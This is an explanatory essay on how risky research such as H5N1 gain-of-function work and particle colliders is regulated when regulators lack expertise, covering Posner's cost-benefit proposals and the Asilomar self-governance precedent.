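# Regulating risky scientific research when regulators lack technical expertise

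## Who decides whether a dangerous experiment may go ahead

Risky research is research whose conduct or results could seriously harm people who have no part in it, such as the neighbors of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses or, in the most extreme scenarios, everybody on Earth. Regulators are the bodies with authority to permit such work, attach conditions to it or stop it, including government agencies, research funders, university committees and courts. Many of the people who hold this authority are lawyers, judges, legislators or career officials who cannot assess the science themselves, and those with the expertise to do so are often the ones who want to do the experiment.

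Two influenza studies drew public attention to this difficulty. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced at a conference in Malta that his team had engineered an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin presented similar results soon afterwards. Both studies were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties and, in the contested cases, makes a pathogen more dangerous. According to Rozell's *Dangerous Science* (2020), people had so far caught H5N1 mainly through direct contact with birds, but estimates of its lethality ranged from 1 to 60 percent of those infected, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the 1918 pandemic. In November 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the two papers without their methods. A World Health Organization expert panel then favored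 full publication, and in March 2012 the board reversed its recommendation. Critics thought it had given in to pressure from scientists.

By then, researchers had already created the viruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had paid for both studies to learn how easily H5N1 could become a more serious threat on its own. That is a respectable reason for doing the work, and virologists were the people best able to explain both the reason and the danger.

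### What can go wrong

The most familiar way for research to hurt outsiders is through an accident, such as a pathogen escaping or a sample going to the wrong address. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes a Defense Department laboratory that inadvertently shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. As far as the agencies know, nobody died or fell severely ill.

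Misuse is a separate risk, in which the experiment succeeds and somebody else uses the results to make a weapon. Some security experts feared that skilled bioterrorists might be able to follow the H5N1 methods if they were published, a risk that better laboratory locks would not have reduced. This concern led to the attempt to withhold the methods.

An experiment could also cause damage even when everything works as planned and nobody intends harm. Particle colliders are the usual example. In 1999 a letter raised the possibility that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might cause a catastrophe, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to look into it, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

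Judging these dangers takes different kinds of knowledge. An inspector can learn a good deal about the risk of accidents from a laboratory's equipment, procedures and past mishaps. Assessing misuse requires judging what a hostile person wants and could do, and an intelligence officer may know more about that than a virologist does. Assessing the collider depends almost entirely on theory. The experts in that theory are the people who want to run the machine, and the theory may be incomplete on the very points that determine the risk. Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risks*, asks how a court should evaluate a risk whose nature the experiment is meant to uncover.

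### Where the decision can fall

In the United States a risky experiment may meet a regulator at four points, and it need not meet all of them.

The funder usually decides first, and it can refuse the money, attach conditions to it or take it back. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), for example, scientists and institutions that break the rules on dangerous pathogen work may lose their current federal grants at once and be ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years. Agency officials make the decision. In doubtful cases, a single federal review body is to give them a recommendation. Its members will include specialists in cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics as well as molecular biologists and physicians.

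A funder mostly has power only over the research it funds. In a footnote to the same policy, the U.S. Government acknowledges that ending such research at every American organization would require further legislation. Privately funded research generally falls outside federal policy and guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

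The next decision belongs to a committee inside the university or company that wants to do the work. Institutions with NIH support for genetic engineering research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and the level of physical containment they need. Certain experiments cannot start without its approval. The NIH rule, as quoted on the University of Kansas Medical Center's page *Committee Membership*, requires at least five members with the collective expertise to assess the research. At least two of them must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. These outside members are often lay members, meaning non-specialists, although the rule requires only that they come from outside. The others tend to be colleagues of the applicant. In the early years, according to NIH's *Meeting Summary* of a 2001 conference on these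 committees, university or medical school employees typically staffed them, with faculty and institutional officials in the majority.

The rules on what a committee may decide alone are under revision. A committee now needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level for any project. Under a draft policy that NIH (2026) summarized in August, it would need that approval only for first-time requests involving the two most dangerous classes of microbe, and a single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments for the rest. NIH's *Request for Comment* presents the draft as a way to cut red tape for low-risk work, extend the rules to all biohazards and strengthen the committees. Public comment closed on October 19, 2026.

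A specialist agency has more formal power over a narrower field. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list. When GAO reviewed the program in 2017, the list had 66 entries and 276 laboratories were registered. Congress created the program's legal basis in 1996, after a man obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and expanded it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Laboratories must register, and their staff must pass an FBI security assessment. Inspectors visit before granting or renewing a certificate, which lasts at most three years, and can also visit unannounced. The Congressional Research Service describes the program as the only part of federal biosafety oversight with enforceable legal penalties. But it does not cover experiments on microbes that are not on the list. Large physics experiments run by the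 government have no such outside regulator. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that current law leaves federal agencies to decide whether their own experiments are acceptably safe.

Courts become involved last, and only if somebody sues. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until the case is decided, and can ban the activity permanently at the end. Judges are normally legal generalists who have to learn the science from each side's experts. Johnson describes their task as protecting both the public from science and science from the public. Goldberg (1994) argues in *Culture Clash* that American law gives scientists extraordinary control over the direction of basic research and leaves the courts remarkably weak there, whereas lawyers take charge once a technology reaches the market. This arrangement suits risky research poorly, because some of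 it could do harm before there is any product to regulate. Opponents of particle colliders have gone to court several times without stopping one.

### Competence and independence

Whoever makes the decision needs two things. One is competence, the ability to understand the risk. The other is independence, which means having no stake in the answer. GAO treats them as separate requirements in its list of what effective oversight takes when accidents are rare but far-reaching. The overseer should be structurally distinct from the organizations it oversees, and it should have enough expert staff to make sound assessments of safety and security. (The list also includes access to what needs reviewing, openness toward the people affected and the authority to enforce the rules.)

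A regulator could in principle be both competent and independent, but people become competent in a field at the edge of knowledge mostly by working in it. Someone who can judge whether a modified virus will spread through the air has probably spent years in laboratories that do such experiments, on grants that pay for them, among colleagues whose careers depend on them. Someone with none of these ties has had little reason to learn virology. So the most competent people are often the least independent. The four physicists at Brookhaven were well qualified to judge whether the collider was safe, but Richard Posner, a federal judge who later wrote a book on catastrophic risks, remarked on their stake in the answer.

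The Select Agent Program faces the same tension between expertise and independence inside government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run the program jointly, and both own laboratories that it regulates. Officials told GAO that this had advantages, because inspectors could ask scientists elsewhere in their agency about unfamiliar techniques or equipment. The officials also said that they tried to limit such requests to avoid raising concerns about conflicts of interest.

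In 2012 the two agencies agreed that the animal and plant service would lead inspections of CDC's own laboratories. CDC inspectors still took part because they had the expertise in human pathogens. A later amendment put CDC in charge of inspecting the Agriculture Department's laboratories, but the animal and plant service still led at least three of those inspections. Its officials said they had overlooked the change. Some of this is ordinary bureaucratic confusion, but the CDC inspectors' presence is harder to explain that way, since without them the inspections would have been more independent but less well informed. Great Britain separates the functions more clearly by placing laboratory oversight under an independent health and safety agency, though such an agency still has to find experts.

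Membership rules differ in how they balance expertise against outside representation. NIH requires biosafety committees to include two members from outside the institution. For the new institutional bodies that will screen dangerous pathogen research, the U.S. Government requires at least five members with life-science expertise but only encourages institutions to add people from the local community. Members must have no conflict of interest with the research under review. This excludes an applicant's collaborators, but presumably not colleagues in another department, even though their shared employer depends partly on research grants.

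### Information asymmetry and regulatory capture

A regulator that lacks technical competence can face information asymmetry, which means that the regulated party knows more about the risk than the regulator does. An applicant knows which pilot experiments failed, which safeguards people in the laboratory actually follow and which alternative designs would have been safer but slower, while the regulator sees a written proposal. Under the 2026 pathogen policy, the scientist first determines whether a project might count as dangerous and attests to the answer in writing. The institution and the funding agency then check that answer, and the federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. The test for dangerous potential also requires expertise, because it is based on what people with relevant scientific knowledge would expect to happen.

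A regulator without technical expertise may concentrate on what it can easily check. Officials of the animal and plant service told GAO that inspectors could easily confirm that a door had a lock, but found it harder to tell whether a laboratory carried out its procedures safely. Outside experts complained that inspectors spent too long counting vials, although a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Some laboratories described time-consuming record reviews to make sure that "Rob" in one document matched "Robert" in another. Lack of expertise only partly explains this focus, because the program began as a response to terrorism and its officials felt bound to put security first.

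A regulator faces information asymmetry when scientists know something it does not, and uncertainty when nobody knows, as with some of the physics behind the collider scenarios. Disclosure or better questions may help with information asymmetry, but even the most candid expert cannot supply an answer that nobody has. Many real cases involve both problems, and an outsider may find it hard to tell them apart.

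Regulatory capture means that regulation has come to serve the interests of the regulated party instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. Officials may come to see a field's problems much as its researchers do because they trained in it, hope to work in it again, or hear from nobody else. Information asymmetry makes capture easier, since a regulator that cannot check what it hears has to rely on the people it regulates. But a regulator that lacks expertise may instead be hostile and block useful work, and a very knowledgeable one may still be captured. A conflict of interest does not prove capture either. GAO found that the Select Agent Program's structure could impair its independence, but that finding does not show that inspectors were lenient with their own agencies' laboratories.

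### Five responses

People who have thought about this problem disagree about which part of it to fix. Their proposals fall roughly into five groups:

- Train the lawyers, so that judges, legislators and officials know enough science and statistics to follow the argument themselves, as Posner recommends.
- Leave oversight to the scientists who understand the work, through their own norms, committees and voluntary pauses, an arrangement known as self-governance.
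- Independent experts could sit in the deciding body itself, for example in a "science court", a proposed tribunal where scientists would hear opposing experts and rule on disputed facts while leaving value choices to others.
- Non-experts could keep the decision but judge the procedure instead of the science, asking who assessed the risk, what they stood to gain and how well their reasoning has held up.
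- Governments could rely on rules that demand less knowledge of the regulator, such as outright bans, liability for damage and compulsory insurance.

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether training in science and numbers improves people's decisions, which anyone who wants to educate the judges has to believe. The second is whether a regulator that depends on the regulated for its expertise decides differently as a result. If the effect is small, finding independent experts is hardly worth the trouble. The third is whether experts estimate the risks of their own work reliably. Self-governance depends on this more than any other proposal does. Judging the procedure appeals mainly to people who distrust those estimates but doubt that a judge could produce better ones. Someone who is pessimistic about all three questions will probably favor bans or insurance.

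## Train more lawyers and judges in science and numbers

The best-known argument for educating the regulators comes from Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leading advocate of applying economics to law. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he looked at dangers that could end civilization, including asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and an accident in a particle collider. He argued that governments did so little about them partly because few people in government or law understood the science. But he also wrote, as quoted in Hemel's *The End of the World As We Know It?*, that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists."

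Posner worries that science aims at knowledge while law is concerned with action, and that scientists usually have something to gain from going ahead. He does not accuse them of bad motives. In *Anti-Prognostication*, a detailed review of Posner's book, Stone (2005) writes that the four Brookhaven assessors stood to gain prestige, career advancement and personal satisfaction if the collider succeeded. The physicist Joseph Kapusta (2008) defends them in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, writing that the two experimentalists had apparently never worked in the same collaboration and that physicists relish challenging one another's calculations. That is a fair answer to a charge of collusion, but it leaves most of Posner's worry unanswered, because a whole field can share an interest in seeing a machine switched on.

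A disinterested physicist may be able to work out how likely a disaster is, but physics cannot determine what chance of disaster other people should accept for the sake of knowledge. In his review *The Big One*, Parson (2007) harshly criticizes much of the book but agrees that research which uses vast public resources and imposes public risks is legitimately subject to public control.

Posner thought lawyers were failing to exercise that control. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, the chapter that sets out his reforms, he complains that law does little to control catastrophic risks and may even increase them, because the profession exaggerates how much strong measures against terrorism would harm civil liberties. He concludes that the legal system cannot deal with technically difficult questions unless more lawyers and judges are "comfortable" with them.

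### What it means to be comfortable with science

Posner's model is antitrust law, the law against monopolies and price-fixing. Few antitrust lawyers are economists, but they know some economics, work with economists, and understand that economics decides many of their cases. In his view this is enough to run an economically sophisticated body of law satisfactorily, though not perfectly. Being comfortable with science in this sense presumably requires a lawyer to recognize which questions are scientific, find someone who can answer them, and follow the answer well enough to notice a gap. It does not require knowing the answers to hard scientific questions or reasoning as a scientist does. Posner wanted more lawyers to reach this level, though not all of them.

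The comparison has limits. He admits that lawyers find economics easier than the natural sciences, partly because law schools teach it inside ordinary courses on torts, securities or bankruptcy. Antitrust lawyers also get steady practice with economics, whereas a judge might see one collider case in a career. And mastering some virology doesn't prepare a judge for particle physics. The skills that carry over between fields are mostly quantitative, such as knowing how to handle a small probability or tell strong evidence from weak.

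Nine years after the book, Posner found an example of the problem in his own court. In *Jackson v. Pollion* (2013), an Illinois prisoner with high blood pressure sued a nurse practitioner and a counselor because he had gone three weeks without his medication. According to the ABA Journal's *Posner*, the prisoner blamed the gap for loss of vision, nosebleeds, headaches and light-headedness. His reading afterwards was 142/78, barely above the normal limit of 140/90, and light-headedness is a symptom of low blood pressure, not high. The opinion, available on vLex, adds that a single reading means little because blood pressure fluctuates even in patients who take their pills. The prisoner's lawyer cited no medical literature, the defense lawyers largely ignored the issue, and two judges assumed that the prisoner could show a serious medical condition.

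Posner blamed a profession full of people who say they chose law over a technical field because of a "math block." He wrote that "the legal profession must get over its fear and loathing of science," a line Justia quotes in its summary of *Jackson v. Pollion* (2013).

The case supports a modest version of Posner's argument. The lower court had already dismissed the suit on another ground, that neither defendant had been deliberately indifferent, so the scientific lapse wasted time (the case had taken four years) but did not change the result. One of Posner's colleagues, Judge William Bauer, wrote separately that he would have stopped after stating that ground. Checking a blood-pressure reading against the normal range also takes no special training, and Posner was perhaps really complaining about an unwillingness to look.

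Posner had made a similar complaint about Justice Antonin Scalia, who declined to join the passages on molecular biology in a Supreme Court decision about gene patents because he could not vouch for them from his own knowledge. *Posner v. Scalia Round XIX* (Blackman, 2013) praises Scalia's humility. Posner asked how Scalia could have joined the decision at all if he did not understand the genetics. It is a good question, because a judge who cannot assess the science still has to rule for one side. But the *Jackson* opinion also cites an older complaint that points toward a different remedy. In 1911 Judge Learned Hand, faced with a patent dispute about chemistry, protested that the law let a man who lacked the rudiments of the subject decide it. He asked for impartial scientific help, rather than for judges who had studied chemistry.

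### Law schools, a science court and a federal board

Posner offered his reforms for discussion, not immediate adoption. The most direct was to change legal education. Stone reports his suggestion that law schools could require students to show proficiency in a natural science. Kapusta quotes a milder passage, in which Posner wanted programs that would leave "a nontrivial number of lawyers" comfortable with scientific methods and vocabulary. Kapusta calls the idea splendid but doubts that many law schools are ready for it. He adds that the few law students with a scientific background nearly always go into patent law or a closely related field, where the pay is better, while Posner needs them as judges and in public service. Stone objects that a science requirement fits badly with Posner's earlier wish to shorten law school to two years, and that Posner never did a cost-benefit analysis of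 the longer course.

Few law schools seem to have taken up the proposal. Nathan Schachtman, a practicing lawyer who taught statistics at Columbia Law School for almost ten years, writes in the Martin Center's *STEM-ing the Tide of Scientific and Mathematical Illiteracy in the Law* that only a handful offer such a course. His best example of the errors that result comes from O.J. Simpson's murder trial. Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor on the defense team, argued that Simpson's history of beating his wife was irrelevant because fewer than 1 in 1,000 abused wives are later murdered by their husbands. But Nicole Simpson had been murdered, and among abused wives who have been murdered, the abusive husband is the killer in more than 80 percent of cases. A lawyer needs almost no mathematics to spot the mistake, only the habit of asking which group a percentage refers to.

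Posner also considered a science court, whose judges would each have an education in one of the physical sciences, but he was ambivalent about it. Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, points out that the closest existing model was the specialized federal court for patent appeals, and that Posner saw no convincing evidence that it did better than generalist courts had.

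His third proposal was that Congress consider requiring a federal board to review every research project in specified fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, and forbid any that created "an undue risk to human survival." The board would also create the kind of jobs he wanted law schools to prepare people for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) proposes a milder approach, a government-wide search for measures that would address catastrophic risks and be worth their cost. The White House office that reviews federal regulations would oversee the search, with help from other agencies and at least one round of public comment. It would not rule on individual experiments.

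Libertarians object that Posner is asking the government to control a danger that the government itself creates. The Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006) points out that the US Department of Energy owns the Brookhaven collider and that, as Posner admits, private investors would have little reason to build one. On this view, the simple remedy is for the government to stop paying for colliders. Posner dismissed that as politically unrealistic. The reviewer replies that scientists are hardly such a powerful lobby, and predicts that politics would corrupt a federal cost-benefit review anyway.

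The objection has some force for colliders, because a government that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a machine is not a neutral judge of it. It has much less force for biology, where a private company can pay for dangerous experiments. The reviewer more or less concedes this in a footnote about a billionaire who builds his own collider. The reviewer writes that probably nobody should be free to do that, because the harm could not be limited to people who had consented. So someone would still have to decide which private experiments carry that kind of risk.

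### The collider as an exercise

Posner's discussion of the Brookhaven collider shows the kind of reasoning he wanted lawyers to be capable of. The feared accident involves strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, which physicists think highly unlikely, it could absorb the atoms around it and keep growing until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 meters across.

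Posner started with an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, which Stone sets out in full. The collider cost $600 million to build and about $130 million a year to run, and Posner assumed it would operate for ten years. He discounted future amounts by 3 percent a year to express them in present money, which puts the running costs at about $1.1 billion and the total at $1.7 billion. He guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the ten years after discounting. Without counting the risk of catastrophe, the benefits exceed the costs by $400 million.

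Posner next put a dollar value on human extinction. He doubled the 6 billion people then alive, as a crude allowance for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000, which gives $600 trillion. The $50,000 is strangely low. Economists usually infer the value of a life from what people demand for accepting a small risk. If workers want $7,000 to bear a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, for example, they value a life at $7 million. Posner cut that figure more than a hundredfold, arguing that people demand next to nothing for bearing extremely small risks.

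Parson is not persuaded by any of Posner's reasons for putting such a low price on each life. People will pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but that does not mean that each life is worth less. The low price still makes Posner's conclusion cautious, because a normal price would make the collider look worse.

Finally he assumed, for the sake of argument, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction in each year of operation, a figure between the estimates of two teams of physicists. Multiplying it by the loss gives the expected loss:

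$600 trillion × 1/10,000,000 = $60 million a year

Over ten years, after discounting, this comes to about $500 million. Adding it to the $1.7 billion raises the cost of the collider to $2.2 billion, so a risk that sounds negligible is enough to make the cost exceed the benefits by $100 million.

Parson then repeats the analysis with a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, the upper limit that a team at the European laboratory CERN had calculated. The expected loss falls to about $10 million over ten years, and the collider is again worth building. But this result is no more stable than the earlier one, because valuing each life at $5 million, which is closer to the usual estimates, raises the expected loss to about $1 billion at the same risk.

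| Annual chance of extinction | Value per life | Expected loss over ten years | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | any | none | $400 million gain |
| 1 in 10 million | $50,000 | $500 million | $100 million loss |
| 1 in 500 million | $50,000 | $10 million | $390 million gain |
| 1 in 500 million | $5 million | $1 billion | $600 million loss |

The benefits are just as uncertain. Parson notes that if the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, nobody should have built the collider, even if it was perfectly safe.

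Someone who can follow the sum can also check how Posner used it. Stone reports that he took it as a reason to close the collider, at least temporarily. But the machine had already been running for four years, and closing it would not have recovered the $600 million spent on construction. Another year of operation would have cost $130 million plus $60 million in expected loss, and would have produced $250 million in benefits. On Posner's own figures, the collider was worth keeping open even though it had not been worth building. Closing it would have made sense only if the risk was above about 1 in 5 million a year.

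The period a probability covers matters as much. Hemel reads Posner's 1 in 10 million as the risk over the whole decade, while Stone and Parson read it as the annual risk. On Hemel's reading, the expected loss is only about $50 million, and the collider easily passes a cost-benefit test.

### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

For many catastrophes, nobody can estimate a probability, so Posner proposed working backwards from current spending, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides what society spends each year to avoid a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability at which the expected loss would equal current spending. If the real probability is likely to be much higher, society should be spending more.

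Posner's clearest example is asteroids. Governments were spending about $3.9 million a year on tracking them. He put the loss from a strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, using $2 million per life because this risk is larger than the collider's. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 770 million a year, but a British task force had estimated 1 in 250,000, which is about 3,000 times higher.

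The implied probability of an attack depends heavily on what counts as spending. In a 2005 talk Posner compared $2 billion a year of spending against bioterrorism with a loss of $1 quadrillion from an attack that killed 100 million Americans, which implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objects that he left out intelligence work, military operations and medical research, which also protect against such an attack. Its guess is that including them would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That would require between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year of relevant spending, which seems high. But the objection is sound in principle, and nobody can say exactly which spending is relevant.

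Parson's deeper objection is that Posner compares totals, and total spending may be a poor guide to what another dollar would achieve. Posner's method resembles Learned Hand's 1947 test for negligence, under which people are liable if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. But economists read that test as a rule about whether one more dollar spent on safety would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm.

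A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let *E* be annual spending on avoidance, *L* the loss and *P* the annual probability of the disaster, which falls as spending rises. The best policy minimizes *E* + *P* × *L*, the cost of prevention plus the expected loss that remains. Suppose that each 1 percent increase in spending lowers the probability by *a* percent. The best level of spending then satisfies

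*E* / *L* = *a* × *P*

Posner's method treats *E* / *L* = *P* as the target, which is right only if *a* equals 1. If spending is not very effective and *a* is 0.1, the right amount to spend is a tenth of what his method implies. If nothing can reduce the risk, the right amount is zero, however large the loss would be. If a cheap measure would remove the risk completely, the right amount may be far below the expected loss.

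Parson is fairly forgiving about this, because Posner used the method only for rough comparisons between numbers that are far apart. The asteroid result still holds, since even if *a* were as low as 0.01, a gap of 3,000 would justify about thirty times what was being spent at the time. But the method can't be used to decide what to buy. Telescopes only give warning of an asteroid, and Parson notes that nobody was then developing a way to deflect one. The method is nearly useless for the collider, since almost the only way to reduce the risk is not to run the machine.

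Evaluating catastrophes one at a time creates another difficulty. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes, because averting each one may be worth the cost on its own while averting all of them may not be. Still, later work by Shulman and Thornley supports Posner's broad conclusion. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk, without any special weight for the distant future.

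### What guessed numbers are good for

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people judge risks, asks in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005) how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some of these risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big they are. He thinks the book moves past this weakness rather quickly. But he reads Posner as wanting economics to inform decisions, not dictate them, which is a more defensible aim. Parson reaches a similar but less favourable verdict. He says the calculations impose a "salutary discipline" and help somewhat in framing the questions, but don't help in answering them. He also suspects that officials would often work out the numbers afterwards, to justify a decision they had already made for other reasons.

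Even with guesses for inputs, a lawyer who did the collider exercise would gain several things, the most useful of which is a threshold. On Posner's figures, the verdict on building the collider changes at a probability of about 1 in 12 million a year, only slightly below the one he happened to choose. A judge therefore needs to know only whether the physicists can defend a number well below 1 in 12 million, and on what grounds, rather than the true probability. Physicists at Harvard told Hemel that the risk was effectively zero and that the whole analysis was therefore pointless. They may well have been right about the risk, but "effectively zero" is still a claim that the probability falls below the threshold, and a lawyer can ask them to support it.

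The exercise also guards against being reassured by a small probability. Some physicists who put upper limits on the strangelet risk, including at first the Brookhaven team, suggested that the limits were reassuring in themselves. Kent (2003), a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, replied that they were not, once multiplied by the number of people who would die. The Brookhaven team also had theoretical arguments, independent of the limits, that it considered decisive. A lawyer can easily multiply a probability by a loss, but has to remember to do it.

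A trained lawyer might also ask what kind of probability the experts mean. Kapusta compares the collider with a lottery, in which somebody is bound to win eventually. The collider may never destroy the Earth however long it runs, because the small number mostly reflects doubt about whether the laws of nature allow dangerous strangelets at all. The kind of probability affects how much a safe record proves. Posner argued that four years without a disaster had not refuted the low estimates. That is correct if each year carries a separate 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, since four safe years would then be expected. But if the doubt is about the laws of nature, and dangerous laws would have produced a disaster quickly, then four safe years are strong evidence that the laws are harmless. Stone makes part of this point when he argues that safe operation should have lowered the estimate further.

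Such training would not make lawyers reliable judges of other fields. Posner was about as comfortable with numbers as a judge is likely to be, and specialists still found mistakes in his work. Parson complains that Posner accepted the claim that climate scientists exaggerate dangers to win research money, although calls to cut emissions would more likely move money away from climate science. Fischhoff found that Posner's conclusions about psychology often did not match the research, and that he gave sources of very different quality the same weight. Fischhoff wants outsiders to a field to say what kind of evidence they are relying on, using a ranking that runs from statistical summaries of all the research down to partisan polemics. Ranking evidence this way seems easier to teach in law school than physics.

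Posner also made an arithmetic error. He compared $1.7 billion of annual spending on climate change with a loss of $66.6 trillion and reported an implied probability of 1 in 388,000, when the correct answer is about 1 in 39,000. After correcting this and counting the spending more fully, Parson concludes that existing efforts might have been about right, which removes much of Posner's case for spending more. Parson could find the error because Posner had published the figures he divided. Others can't check a judge's estimate this way if the judge simply calls a risk negligible.

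## Leave oversight to the scientists who understand the work

The biochemist Maxine Singer shared Posner's low opinion of lawyers' grasp of science. She wrote in 1985 that most lawyers and judges "are incapable of dealing adequately with technical issues," as the law professor Harold Green reports in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*. Like Posner, she wanted to educate them, and she suggested putting science questions on the law school admission test. Supporters of self-governance share this complaint but conclude that the people who already understand the research should oversee it.

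Supporters of this approach mainly argue that scientists have knowledge no course can supply. Someone who works with viruses every day knows which steps tend to go wrong and which precautions tired people skip. Scientists also tend to come to agree on what counts as sound work. According to Green, the legal scholar Steven Goldberg thinks this agreement often makes it rational for outsiders to rely on the scientific community's judgment.

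Supporters add that researchers can change their practice within weeks of a discovery, while a legislature may need years. They also expect better compliance, because people are more likely to follow rules that they helped to write and think sensible. Safety depends on this willingness to comply, since no inspector can watch every bench.

Singer illustrated the danger of ignorance with Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who persuaded the Soviet government in the 1930s that classical genetics was wrong. Green replies that Lysenko was himself a scientist, if a poorly educated one. Supporters of self-governance therefore can't argue for trusting anyone with scientific credentials. Their argument depends on a community whose members are free to correct one another, and they usually cite the molecular biologists of the 1970s as the example.

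### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, often from different species. The first experiments in the early 1970s were promising, but nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying foreign genes might cause disease. Researchers themselves raised the alarm. After a conference in June 1973, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll published a letter of concern, and the National Academy of Sciences took up the matter.

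The Academy "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists," in the words of Time's *DOOMSDAY*, by forming a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University. Berg had earlier given up a plan to put genes from a tumor virus into bacteria. He recalled being "really shocked" when other scientists requested the materials for the same kind of experiment. An outside regulator would probably never have seen those requests, but they also showed that Berg's decision to give up his own experiment had not deterred others.

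The committee met in April 1974 and published an open letter that July. Its members, all leading molecular biologists and biochemists according to Encyclopedia.com's *Asilomar Conference*, asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment: giving bacteria drug resistance they did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They advised only that a third type, which used DNA from animal cells, should "not be undertaken lightly," as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to draft guidelines, and they called for an international conference. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated dangers, and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

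Many scientists protested the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that it was "universally observed." This is good evidence for the claim about compliance, but the conditions were unusually favorable because the field was young, the pause covered only a few kinds of experiment, and researchers could expect a conference within months to settle what came next.

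### Asilomar

The conference met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. Berg chaired the organizing committee, which included Singer. About 150 scientists attended, along with some journalists. Green was one of five invited nonscientists, all lawyers. On the first evening, a young molecular biologist learned that Green was a lawyer and asked him, "What are you doing here?"

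The participants had to judge dangers they could not study without running some of the experiments in question. *Trust in Science*, an article on bans in biotechnology, quotes one of them, Philippe Kourilsky, describing the benefits and hazards as locked in "concentric circles of ignorance." The participants addressed this problem with containment, which uses barriers to keep an organism away from people and the environment. With good enough barriers, researchers could do the work while learning about its risks.

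Three working groups had made preliminary assessments of the hazards, one for each broad class of genetic material. The conference then adopted two principles, set out in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: scientists should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and they should match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

In practice, this meant asking where the DNA came from, what it might do in its new host and how easily that host could spread. The answers determined which of four levels of physical containment an experiment needed, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities. Scientists could add biological containment by using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted the standards to be strictest at the start, with room to relax them as knowledge improved. They also agreed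 that some experiments were too dangerous for any facility then available.

The scheme needed only a rough ranking of experiments by risk, not the estimate of the probability of disaster that Posner's arithmetic would later require. Scientists can probably rank experiments more reliably than they can estimate that probability, but a ranking can't establish whether the riskiest experiments are worth doing at all.

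On the last evening of the conference, the lawyers spoke about liability. Roger Dworkin, a law professor from Indiana, warned the scientists that ordinary injury law already applied to them, and that someone harmed by an escaped organism could bring a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. A researcher who had ignored precautions the whole field thought necessary would presumably have struggled to defend that in court. The next morning, the participants approved strict rules by a large majority. Histories of the conference often credit the lawyers with helping to bring about this result, though the organizers had favored containment before anyone mentioned a lawsuit. If the lawyers did make a difference, the most famous case of scientific self-governance succeeded partly because scientists could be sued.

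### Who chose the risks

The conference's organizers chose which risks it would address. In the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write that its purpose was to review scientific progress and discuss how to deal with potential biohazards. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. *CRISPR as agent*, a study of scientists' metaphors, finds "construct", "create" and their variants nine times in the conference's summary statement. It connects this language with a belief that scientists who could build new organisms could also build containment to restrain them.

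The narrow agenda was defensible, provided somebody else was going to take up what it left out. Four days were barely enough to cover the laboratory hazards, and molecular biologists had no special competence in the ethics of human genetics or the intentions of hostile governments.

They were also less competent at handling the hazards than the argument for self-governance suggests. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that biochemists did most of the early experiments and had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

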